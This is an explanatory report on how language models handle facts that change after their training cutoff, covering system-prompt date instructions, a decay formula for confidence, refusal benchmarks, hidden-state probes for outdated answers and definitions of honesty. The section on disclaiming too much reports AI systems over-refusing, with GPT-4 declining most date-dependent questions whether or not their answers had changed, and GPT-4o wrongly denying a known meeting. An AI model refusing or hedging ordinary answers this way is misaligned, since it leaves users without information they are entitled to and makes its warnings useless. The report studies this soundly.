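Developers can also address the problem after training, through the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can see how its instructions have changed.

The May 2025 system prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 gave the current date in its second line. It set the reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2025 and instructed the model to answer from the standpoint of that month, as the Opus 5 prompt later did for May 2026. The model was to neither agree nor disagree with claims about later events, and to tell the user that it couldn't know whether they were true. Anthropic's documentation, however, listed training data up to March 2025. In *Highlights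 from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the software developer Willison (2025) suggests that the earlier date may have kept the model from confidently repeating incomplete information from February and March.

The same prompt included a note that Donald Trump had won the November 2024 election and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Both events fell before the stated limit, so in principle the note should have been unnecessary. Willison thinks it was there because models had learned to reject Trump's false claims that he won in 2020. Alternatively, it may have been added because the model had seen much less text about his return to office than about the previous four years.

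Anthropic included much the same instruction on current officeholders in its April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 as in the Opus 5 prompt. The limit of reliable knowledge was the end of January 2026, about two and a half months before the prompt's date. The gap was nearly four months for the Claude 4 models.

Anthropic published the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and reproduces it in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The prompt gives a cutoff at the end of June 2026, which reduces the gap to two months. The documentation now gives June 2026 for the training data as well, so the earlier discrepancy has disappeared. The instruction on officeholders remains. The prompt also instructs the model to direct the user to web search wherever its knowledge could be out of date, and to mention the cutoff only when relevant. The model should "neither confirm nor deny" claims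 about later events that it can't check without searching.

The Fable 5.1 prompt also explains that if a user changes models during a conversation, an earlier message may give a different knowledge cutoff from the current model's and still be accurate.

Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that the date in Claude's system prompt has moved and now appears only once, a few lines from the end. He connects this with caching, in which a company saves computation by reusing its processing of the part of a prompt that hasn't changed. If the date were near the beginning, the system would have to process everything after it again whenever the date changed.

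Under these instructions, a model without search should have answered Wired's question about Maduro by saying that it couldn't tell whether the capture had happened. But an instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently had the correct date when it denied that 2027 was next year, and experiments have found that a date in the system prompt often barely changes a model's factual answers.

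The Fable 5.1 paragraph on the cutoff also has no guidance on how to treat search results that seem implausible, which was the difficulty in the Gemini 3 traces. Anthropic may cover this in its separate, unpublished instructions for the search tool. In a leaked version of those instructions from May 2025, which Willison quotes, Anthropic told Claude to search immediately on time-sensitive topics. If it was unclear whether a question needed a search, Claude was to answer directly and offer to run one.

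## What calibration requires for facts that change

Anthropic tells its models to warn that information about officeholders may be outdated. The same warning can accompany an answer that is almost certainly still right or one that is probably wrong. To be calibrated, a model must estimate how likely the fact is to have changed since its training cutoff and express less confidence when a change is more likely.

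### How confidence should fall with time

Suppose a fact changes r times a year on average, and that this rate is constant. In a short interval of d years, the chance of a change is about rd, so the chance of no change is 1 − rd. A gap of t years contains t/d such intervals, and the chance of no change in any of them is (1 − rd)^(t/d). As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt). A calibrated model's confidence is therefore

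confidence now = confidence at the cutoff × exp(−rt).

Suppose a model was 95 percent confident at its cutoff that B coached the team. If coaches change at a rate of 0.25 a year, or once every four years on average, and two years have passed, the chance that nothing has changed is exp(−0.5), or about 61 percent. The model's confidence that B is still the coach should then be 0.95 × 0.61, or about 58 percent. This ignores the small chance that B left and came back, or that an answer wrong at the cutoff has since become right.

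A rate of 0.25 a year is realistic for some questions. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) uses 322 questions whose answers depend on the date. The answers to 157 changed between 2018 and 2021, which implies a constant rate of about 0.22 a year. The rate across all the questions people ask an assistant would be lower, since many have permanent answers.

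The model also needs to know t. Suppose its prompt contains no date, and it assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to gaps of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 years. These numbers are also illustrative. Its confidence should then be

0.95 × (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.54) ≈ 0.67.

This is higher than 58 percent mainly because the average gap is 1.5 years instead of two. If the gap were known to be exactly 1.5 years, the right confidence would be 65 percent, so uncertainty about the date makes little difference by itself. Assuming that no time has passed matters much more, because confidence then stays at 95 percent. That assumption is almost always wrong for a model in use, since even a new model is usually months past its cutoff.

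The 67 percent figure is calibrated over all the dates on which people might ask. If someone asks exactly two years after the cutoff, the figure is nine points too high, and the model can't correct it without the date.

### Where a constant rate fails

Many offices change hands on known dates. If a president's fixed term ends in January and the law bars another term, the chance that the president is still in office is close to 100 percent the week before and zero the week after. The constant-rate formula gives nearly the same number for both weeks. A scheduled election also makes a change more likely around a known date, although the incumbent may win.

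If an organization announced a successor before the cutoff, the model may already have learned the name. If it has, it should give the successor's name with high confidence after the handover date, rather than only lowering its confidence in the old name.

The formula can accommodate a rate that varies. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, a 2022 paper on how to value future rewards, gives the *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) version, in which the rate at each moment u is r(u) and the chance of no change is

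exp(−∫₀ᵗ r(u) du).

An election then appears as a sharp peak in r(u).

Facts also change at different rates, and using the average rate underestimates how many still hold. If half of a set of facts never change and half change at a rate of 0.5 a year, the average rate is 0.25. After two years, about 68 percent of the facts still hold, but the average rate implies 61 percent. The longer a fact has held, the more likely it is to be a permanent one, so its age is some evidence that it will continue to hold.

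In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) found this pattern in the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. The longer content had stood, the less likely editors were to replace it. Many of these edits changed only the wording, so the result is weaker evidence about how often facts change. The pattern also held in simulated medical records, except for chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give on fixed schedules, similar to a term of office.

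Karhade also used simulated data to test whether a single rate of decay could help rank stored facts by whether they were still current. The ranking score fell from 0.274 without decay to 0.015 with it, because the single rate pushed permanent facts down the list. Using separate rates for different kinds of fact, settings and subjects raised the score to 0.260, still slightly below the score without decay.

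### Calibration at the cutoff and at the time of asking

If a model gives a thousand answers with 95 percent confidence and 950 of them were correct at its training cutoff, it is calibrated for that date. If the answers go out of date at a continuous rate of 0.25 per year, only about 576 of them are still correct two years later. If the model, which has not changed, still reports 95 percent confidence, it is badly overconfident for the date of the question.

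Zhang and Choi measured this loss in Google's language model T5, which they had trained on answers from 2018. Its accuracy fell from 36 to 17 percent when they graded it against the correct answers for 2021. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers by confidence, divided them into ten equal groups and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This calibration error doubled from 0.13 to 0.26.

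They then multiplied each answer's confidence by the estimated chance that the fact had lasted through the three-year gap. A separate model trained on records of how long other facts lasted made these estimates. This reduced the error to 0.131, about the same as in 2018. Subtracting the same amount from every answer's confidence, with the same total reduction, reduced the error only to 0.180. The formula's method therefore works in practice, at least when the discount varies from fact to fact.

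The discount did not make T5 better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A correct answer had a 77 percent chance of having higher confidence than an incorrect one, both before and after the discount. A second system, which looked up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, improved slightly on this measure, from 63 to 65 percent. Giving that system a 2021 copy raised its accuracy from 17 to 20 percent but left its calibration error at 0.37. Keeping the 2018 copy and discounting the system's confidence lowered the error to 0.24.

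Much calibration research leaves out facts that change. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of confidence across languages, filtered out questions such as who runs Apple because the reference answers might be outdated. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also excludes claims whose truth changes over time. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model's confidence reflects what it has learned. But a model could do well on such tests and still be badly calibrated about who holds an office today.

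A model can still be 95 percent confident in 2026 of a dated claim, such as "B coached the team as of 2022", so a model that dates its claims can remain calibrated without a good estimate of how often coaches change or how long ago its training data ended. But a user who wants to know the current coach needs to know how likely it is that B has left.

### Why repeated sampling misses a stale answer

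Semantic entropy and other measures based on repeated sampling can detect uncertainty when a model answers A in some samples and B in others, but they do not help if it answers B every time.

Suppose a model with a 2022 cutoff is asked ten times who coaches a team, and it names B every time. It would have given the same ten answers in 2022, when B was the coach, so no calculation based on those answers can show whether B is still correct. Adding the date to the prompt could change the answers, but Phan and Nguyen found that a date in the system prompt often had little effect.

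*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats across samples. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, and all four types of detection method tested had clear limitations in catching them. Adding a second model improved detection. For stale answers, a second model would help most if it had a later cutoff, since one with the same cutoff may well have learned the same old answer. Elbadry and colleagues instead looked for signs of outdated knowledge in a model's internal activity.

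### Confidence in facts that can change

To apply the formula, a model needs some idea of which facts change and how fast. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models are less confident about changeable facts by comparing three groups of facts from Wikidata: permanent facts with one answer, such as a country's capital; permanent facts with several answers, such as which countries border France; and facts that change, such as a footballer's team. The second group is a control, since a model may be unsure about a footballer's team only because it has read several plausible answers.

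All six models, each with about seven billion parameters, were least confident about the changeable facts, with confidence measured as the probability of the answer's first token.

| Model | Permanent, one answer | Permanent, several answers | Changeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The difference in confidence was small in Llama 2 Chat, the version that Meta trained as an assistant. Its F1 score fell from 56 on permanent facts with one answer to 32 on changeable facts, so its confidence fell much less than its accuracy. Assistant training doesn't always reduce the difference in confidence. In the other two pairs of base and assistant models, the difference was at least as large in the assistant as in the base model.

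Lower confidence doesn't show that a model accounts for the chance that a fact will change. The models had also learned the changeable facts less well, and may have been mixing names from different years. And this kind of confidence can't fall as time passes if the prompt stays the same.

Fierro and colleagues also told the models to imagine that a fact they had learned was different. Five of the six models switched to the new answer more often for changeable facts than for permanent facts with one answer. Marjanović and colleagues found the opposite with Wikipedia passages. Fierro and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they used only facts that the models already gave correctly and confidently. However, an instruction to imagine something is easier to follow than a passage that contradicts what a model has learned.

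Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, tested whether models can estimate how soon an answer will change. Their data set, RecencyQA, contains 4,031 questions sorted into twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". The best of six open models, Google's Gemma 3 27B, chose the right class 52 percent of the time and the right or a neighboring class 79 percent of the time.

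Choosing the class next to the correct one can still cause a large error in confidence. Suppose that answers in the class "within a year" last one year on average and those in "within a few years" last three. After two years, the chance that an answer has not changed is about 14 percent for the first class and 51 percent for the second.

For 1,121 of the questions, how quickly the answer changes depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. For each question, Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma two descriptions of the circumstances that called for different classes. Gemma chose the right class for about 47 percent of the questions with one description and 45 percent with the other, but it was right with both for only 15 percent. If its successes had been independent, that figure would have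 been about 21 percent. Gemma therefore seems to have adjusted poorly to the circumstances.

Llama 3.3 70B assigned the classes, so these scores measure agreement with another language model. Graduate students who checked 240 questions chose the same class 76 percent of the time. The classes are therefore reasonable judgments about how fast answers change, but they don't record how often the answers actually changed.

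### Refusals on either side of the cutoff

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *LLMLagBench* asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. It then compared each model's refusal rates before and after the dates when its accuracy dropped.

| Model | Refusals before the drop | Refusals after the drop |
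|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and it refused 46.8 percent of the questions about events between those dates. All four models refused more often when they had less knowledge, but to very different degrees. GPT-OSS-120B still attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after its accuracy dropped, and its average score on them was 0.19 out of 2.

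These rates probably overstate how well a model would recognize a stale answer. Many of the questions give the date of the event, such as one asking who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A model can detect that the date is after its cutoff or that it has no information about the event. A question about who coaches a team provides neither clue, and the model already has a name from its training data.

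Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested changed facts more directly. They compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions. They expected models to abstain on questions whose correct answer had changed between the two versions, and they counted an answer with a caveat about the cutoff as abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 95 percent of the questions in their outdated-information category. On the FreshQA questions, more accurate models tended to abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues don't establish why, but more accurate models may have answers to more of the questions.

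A high rate of abstention doesn't show that a model can distinguish facts that have changed from facts that haven't. Llama 3.1 8B could have reached 95 percent by adding a caveat to every answer about current affairs.

### Disclaiming too much

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training Llama 3.1 8B into the assistant Tülu 3 made it abstain too often on questions about outdated information. Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable. Llama 3.1's reported cutoff is December 2023, but questions about facts that changed between then and October 2024 counted as ones the model should answer. A model also can't know which facts have changed since its cutoff, so it isn't a mistake for it to be cautious about who coaches a team, even if the coach has stayed.

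Zhang and Choi found a clearer case of excessive caution in GPT-4 in 2023. It declined to answer 95 percent of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, and 79 percent of those whose answers had not. Answers had changed for about 49 percent of all the questions and about 53 percent of the ones GPT-4 declined, so users could learn almost nothing from a refusal about which facts were likely to change.

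A wrong estimate of the cutoff can have the same effect. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before its accuracy dropped in *LLMLagBench*. At a rate of 0.25, adding two years to the gap would reduce its confidence by a further 39 percent.

A model may also deny a fact it learned in training. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when President Biden met Chinese president Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, a month later than the official one, it correctly answered 15 November. Paleka and colleagues note that it may have been guessing, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Either way, its first answer wrongly implied that no meeting was on record, rather than only admitting ignorance.

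*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* defines under-reporting as a model claiming to know less than it does. One of its tests compares a model's accuracy on facts it claims to know with its accuracy on facts it says it doesn't know. If the two are equal, the model's disclaimers don't help predict whether its answers are correct.

Putting a caveat on every answer causes a similar problem. A user who sees the same warning about the capital of Alaska and the coach of a football team can't tell which answer to check, and may learn to ignore the warning. This problem can remain even if a model is perfectly calibrated on average. Suppose half of its answers have a 95 percent chance of being right and half have a 58 percent chance. If it reported 76.5 percent confidence in all of them, it would be calibrated, but the user couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be wrong.

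More specific estimates can also show when a search is worthwhile. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer from memory when the estimated chance that the fact had changed was below 50 percent, and otherwise had a second system search the 2021 Wikipedia. The combination searched for 46 percent of the questions and answered 20.5 percent correctly, compared with 19.6 percent when the second system searched every time. The difference is only about three questions, but the combination needed less than half the searches.

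## Probes of hidden states: a signal that an answer is out of date

When a model names the same former coach in every sample, nothing in its answers shows that the name is out of date. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states (the activations that each layer passes to the next) of six models. It could often detect whether a fact had changed since a model's cutoff. This is puzzling because a model learns nothing from events after its training data ends.

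### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. It multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Researchers fit the weights to labeled examples and leave the model unchanged. Suppose the activations had only two numbers instead of several thousand, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A fact with activations (1.2, 0.4) would score 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and one with activations (0.3, 0.9) would score −0.8. If a positive score means that a fact has changed, the probe would classify only the first fact as changed. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

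Probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers used them to look for properties such as grammatical categories and sentence length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Fierro and colleagues later applied them to facts that change. Their probes distinguished changeable facts from permanent facts that have several answers 74 to 88 percent of the time, even for kinds of fact left out of the probes' training. A classifier that saw only the wording of the question templates was right 60 percent of the time. Models with seven billion parameters therefore represent, to some extent, which kinds of fact tend to change. It is harder to determine whether a particular fact has changed since the cutoff.

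The usual measure of such a classifier is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives three changed facts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six pairs of a changed and an unchanged fact, and the changed fact scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

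### How the drift probe was trained

Elbadry and colleagues' data set has 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Each question names a year, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024?" The six models are assistants from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families, with two to nine billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024.

A fact counts as drifted for a model if the correct officeholder took office after that model's cutoff. The researchers scored the probe only on questions about years after the cutoff. Someone who held a post in 2015 can't have taken office after a 2022 cutoff, so a probe could do well on a mix of years from the year in the question alone. In an earlier version of the paper, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 to 0.98 across all years, but 0.83 to 0.95 on years after the cutoff. In the revised version, the researchers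 used only the training facts to choose which layer to read, and AUROC on years after the cutoff was 0.80 to 0.93, averaging 0.87. They didn't split questions about the same fact between the training and test sets, so the test facts were new to the probe.

### What confidence measures miss

The researchers ran the same test on existing methods for detecting wrong answers. Some use the probabilities of the words in an answer, some compare repeated answers, and others use probes to read truthfulness or uncertainty from the model's activations. Their average AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.56, so they distinguished changed facts from unchanged ones little better than chance.

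However, these methods are meant to detect wrong answers, and a model can be wrong about a fact that hasn't changed. Between 58 and 83 percent of the answers in the whole data set were confabulations, depending on the model. A model that never learned who held a post will probably be unsure of its answer whether or not the holder has since changed. The low scores therefore show that confidence is a poor guide to drift, but not necessarily to stale answers.

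Entropy does somewhat better on stale answers. It averaged 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale-recall answers and 2.93 for confabulations, so the models were on average less certain of stale answers than of correct ones. But the groups overlap heavily. An alarm set at the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55 percent of stale-recall answers, and 31 percent of stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. Zhang and Choi found a similar weakness in T5, whose confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 for 2018 but 0.77 for 2021.

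The drift probe also distinguishes stale-recall errors from anachronisms, which look alike to a user. Elbadry and colleagues found that, in all six models, the probe's average score was positive for stale-recall answers and negative for anachronisms. The probe therefore responds to more than whether the model named a former officeholder. A second probe, trained to separate stale answers from confabulations, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Some of these estimates must be imprecise, since Qwen 2.5 gave only 37 stale answers on drifted facts.

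### Is drift separate from uncertainty?

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The absolute value of the cosine between the drift probe and a probe for correctness was at most 0.08, and for an uncertainty probe it was at most 0.02. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models encode drift separately from whether they are right or unsure.

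The angles alone are weak evidence for this, because two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The probes for correctness and uncertainty were also nearly perpendicular to each other, even though their scores were, as one would expect, correlated.

In a better test, the researchers deleted the parts of the activations that lie along the correctness and uncertainty directions, then retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by no more than 0.001, and by little more than 0.01 when they deleted ten directions for either property. A probe can therefore predict drift without the information that the correctness and uncertainty probes use. Drift and uncertainty are still related in the data. The average difference in activations between changed and unchanged facts overlapped with the corresponding difference for uncertainty,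 with a cosine as high as 0.60 in Llama 2.

### How could a model carry information about later changes?

A model's activations depend only on its parameters and the prompt. If the club had kept B as coach, a model with a 2022 cutoff would have produced the same activations for the same question. The activations therefore can't reflect the change itself, unless the training data included text about it from after the stated cutoff. They can contain information about how likely a change is, and the probe may add information learned from its labels.

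A fact's wording is often enough to estimate roughly how long it will stay true. Zhang and Choi trained models to estimate these durations, and the estimates were within three years of the actual duration for 65 percent of time-dependent facts. Using the average duration for every fact came that close for 11 percent.

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether past rates of change could explain the drift probe's success by building a baseline that uses no activations. For each fact, they divided the number of changes before the cutoff by the number of years on record, then used the constant-rate survival formula to estimate how likely the fact was to change by the year in the question.

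This baseline reached an AUROC of 0.709, better than any of the confidence measures. On the same questions, the drift probe reached 0.905. The probe also did better within each of the four kinds of fact, for example by 0.11 for coaches and 0.16 for owners. The comparison covers only questions about facts that had changed at least once before, which make up 92 percent of the total, because the baseline can't rank the rest. The probe still reached 0.777 on the rest.

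A post's average rate of change therefore doesn't explain the result. But the baseline assumes a constant rate, which ignores election dates, term limits and how long the officeholder has already served. A model could have learned all of these, so the probe may just be predicting ordinary turnover better than the baseline does.

The probe's AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of facts whose officeholders appear least often near a date or a word such as "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text, and 0.945 for the quarter whose officeholders appear most often. This difference fits the explanation above, because a model trained on more text about a post's history has more information for predicting its next change. The counts are only a rough guide, though, because Dolma isn't the training data of any of these six models.

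A model may also retain some trace of when it learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in sequence, replacing real people's names with random ones. A linear probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy, including names not used to train the probe. After 30 more passes through all the sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63 percent. Such a trace could help a probe distinguish new officeholders from old ones. However, it reflects the order of training, and developers don't usually order pre-training text by publication date.

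A model may have read about a succession that was announced or widely expected before its cutoff but took effect later. The controls don't separate these cases from unexpected departures, so they can't rule out this explanation for the probe's results. Scoring the probe only on unexpected changes, such as those after a sudden death, could test it.

**Data later than the stated cutoff.** If the training data runs past the stated cutoff, it may describe the change itself. Elbadry and colleagues tested how much the exact cutoff matters in an extended data set with 18 kinds of fact. They treated each cutoff as uncertain by twelve months in either direction and dropped the 29 percent of the probe's training facts whose label depended on the exact date. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.840, so it doesn't need examples of changes close to the cutoff. The test questions stayed the same,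 however, so later data could still have helped with changes in the first few months after the cutoff. Later data can't explain the probe's performance over most of the period covered. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, for example, so its training data can't include a change in 2025.

The labels could teach a probe which answers changed, because the researchers took them from a 2026 copy of Wikidata, which contains outcomes that the models never saw. If all the governors in a country took office on the same day, four months after a model's cutoff, a probe trained on some of them could learn that questions about that country's governors usually have a changed answer, and then classify the rest correctly. It would need the model's hidden states only to identify the country and the post. Keeping the test facts separate from the training facts doesn't prevent this, because many facts can change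 in one election. Holding out whole countries or leagues would be a stricter test.

To show that the probe detects something specific to each model, Elbadry and colleagues put identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. They chose facts that had changed between the two dates, so only the model with the earlier cutoff had outdated knowledge. That model's probe gave the higher score 97.5 to 99.8 percent of the time. They argue that this rules out any explanation based on the question, such as the fame of the officeholder or the year asked about, because both models got the same question.

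But the probes also differed. Each was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff, so Llama 2's probe was trained to give high scores to changes in 2023 and Gemma's was trained to give them low scores. The two probes could disagree in this way even if both models contained the same information. The largest comparison also used 985 questions, more than a quarter of the data set, so it probably included facts the probes were trained on. Even for Mistral and Llama 3.1, whose cutoffs are only three months apart, the expected probe gave the higher score on 99.2 percent of 128 questions, which seems too high to come only from three extra months of training data.

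The control therefore rules out explanations based on the question alone, but not artifacts of training a separate probe for each model. A more direct test would be to train a probe on Llama 2's activations with the labels for Gemma's later cutoff. If that probe performed as well as Gemma's own, the signal would depend little on what each model had learned by its cutoff.

The probe's performance depends little on how a question is worded. Rewording questions or corrupting some of their characters, without retraining the probe, changed its AUROC by 0.034 on average and by at most 0.063. Removing temporal markers from the questions lowered the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.881.

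Together, the controls make it unlikely that a simple turnover rate or a reaction to particular words explains the result. The most plausible explanation seems to be prediction from detailed knowledge of each post, though the labels probably contribute somewhat.

### Choosing which answers to check

A drift signal could be useful even if it is only a good forecast. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that checks only some of its answers. They ranked the test questions by different scores and sent the top 20 percent to a database with the correct answers.

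| Method of choosing the 20 percent | Outdated answers found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

The correctness probe had the same access to the activations as the drift probe, so access alone doesn't explain why the drift probe did better. The past rate of change came second without using the model at all, so a developer with dated histories of the relevant posts could get much of the benefit by counting changes. For posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where histories are least informative, the drift probe had almost no advantage over entropy. It found 48 percent of outdated answers, and entropy found 44 percent.

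Real searches would do worse than the simulated database, which always returned the right answer. The probe also needs access to activations, which outside users of closed models don't have. It needs examples of facts that have changed since the cutoff too, and a developer can't collect many of those until a model's knowledge has begun to go out of date. The largest model tested has nine billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the results hold for the much larger models behind the leading assistants of 2026.

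### Does the model use the signal?

A successful probe shows that someone can extract information from the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes this from showing that the information affects the model's output. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes a common assumption that linear probes reveal features the model uses, but cautions that such assumptions are not all equally well founded. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that later layers may not be able to use information that a probe can decode. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

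Elbadry and colleagues did this in two ways. In activation patching, they took two questions that differed only in the year and copied activations from one to the other, at one layer and one position in the text. They measured how far this restored the original answer's advantage over its rival:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered).

If the advantage is 4 for the original question, −2 for the altered one and 2.5 after patching, recovery is 4.5/6, or 75 percent. Recovery peaked where the text names the team, place or organization in Llama 2 and Mistral, and at the last token before the answer in the other four models. Every peak was at least 86 percent, so the models use the year in the question when they choose a name. This doesn't show that they use any estimate of whether the fact has changed since their cutoff.

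The other test used a steering direction, the difference between the average activations for stale-recall answers and for correct answers about unchanged facts. The researchers calculated it from questions about heads of government. Removing it changed none of Llama 2's 300 answers and 4 to 9 percent of the answers from three other models. Adding a large amount of it made the stale name less probable in all five models tested and raised the current officeholder's score in most. But when the model's answer was already correct, adding the direction often made that answer less probable and former officeholders more probable. The direction seems to shift probability between competing names regardless of which one is current.

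The steering direction is also almost unrelated to the drift probe's direction, with an average cosine of 0.06, so these tests don't show whether the models use the signal the probe reads. To find out, researchers would have to remove the probe's own direction and check whether a model still warns as often that its answer may be outdated.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. The drift signal is fairly accurate, but without evidence that the model uses it, there is little reason to say that the model believes B has left when it names B as the coach. The activations may contain only the information needed for a forecast, such as the kind of post and the length of B's tenure, with the probe rather than the model combining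 it. Whether an unexpressed signal like this could make the answer dishonest depends partly on how one defines honesty.

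## Whether an out-of-date claim is a failure of honesty or of calibration

Researchers define honesty in language models in several ways, and the same out-of-date answer can count as honest under some definitions but not others.

### Competing definitions

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes standards for what AI systems may assert and defines three properties, each of which must hold for every statement S.

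- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but a system can also be honest without being truthful, or truthful without being honest. If in 2026 the 2022 model believes that B coaches the team and says so, it is honest but not truthful. It would be truthful but not honest if it named C while believing that the reports of C's appointment were a hoax.

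Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard because evaluators can check a statement against the world without settling what a machine believes. Since no system can avoid every error, they propose that AI systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where it should have been feasible for an AI system to recognize this. Whether the likelihood is unacceptable depends partly on the wording. A claim that is more than 50 percent likely to be true can still be unacceptable if it conveys much more confidence than that. Feasibility depends on the information the system had and on what AI systems of the time can do. The system's reason for making the statement doesn't matter.

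*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) uses honesty as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. Under this definition, a failure of calibration is a failure of honesty. The definition doesn't specify how many of these a model can fail and still count as honest.

In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) review earlier definitions and settle on self-knowledge and self-expression as the two requirements for honesty. A model with self-knowledge recognizes what it knows and what it doesn't, so it can admit a gap or express uncertainty. A model with self-expression faithfully expresses its knowledge, whether that knowledge comes from training or from the prompt. The survey places calibration under self-knowledge and treats answers that change with small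 changes to a prompt as failures of self-expression.

*BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for honesty that tests self-knowledge, non-deceptiveness and consistency, described as "not wavering due to irrelevant conditions". One test changes only the separators, spacing and capital letters in a prompt and measures how much the model's accuracy varies.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. To find out what a model believes, they ask it about a fact three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions. They also ask for a response in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide. They count a lie if the neutral answers agree with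 each other and the response contradicts them. They record no belief if the neutral answers disagree, and then nothing the model writes about that fact counts as a lie.

### What "is" refers to

All these definitions are harder to apply to present-tense statements, because "B is the coach" is a different claim each year. A model with a 2022 cutoff may have excellent grounds for the claim about 2022 and poor grounds for the one about 2026.

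Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes a professor who correctly believes that a department meeting starts at noon but is still sitting in his office at noon. He gets up when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. His belief that it starts at noon can't explain why he moved, because he had held it all along. Perry uses the term "locating beliefs" for beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is. People express them with indexicals, words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when.

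Perry also imagines two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could mark all the same sentences as true and still disagree about where they are. Two copies of the 2022 model could be in a similar position if one's prompt were dated 2022 and the other's 2026. They might agree on every dated sentence about the team's history, but only the copy with the later date would have reason to doubt that B is the coach now.

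Cappelen and Dever's 2013 book challenges the idea that indexicals are essential in this way, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* discusses both the book and Perry's response. For stale answers, we need only the weaker claim that nobody can check a present-tense sentence without knowing what date it refers to.

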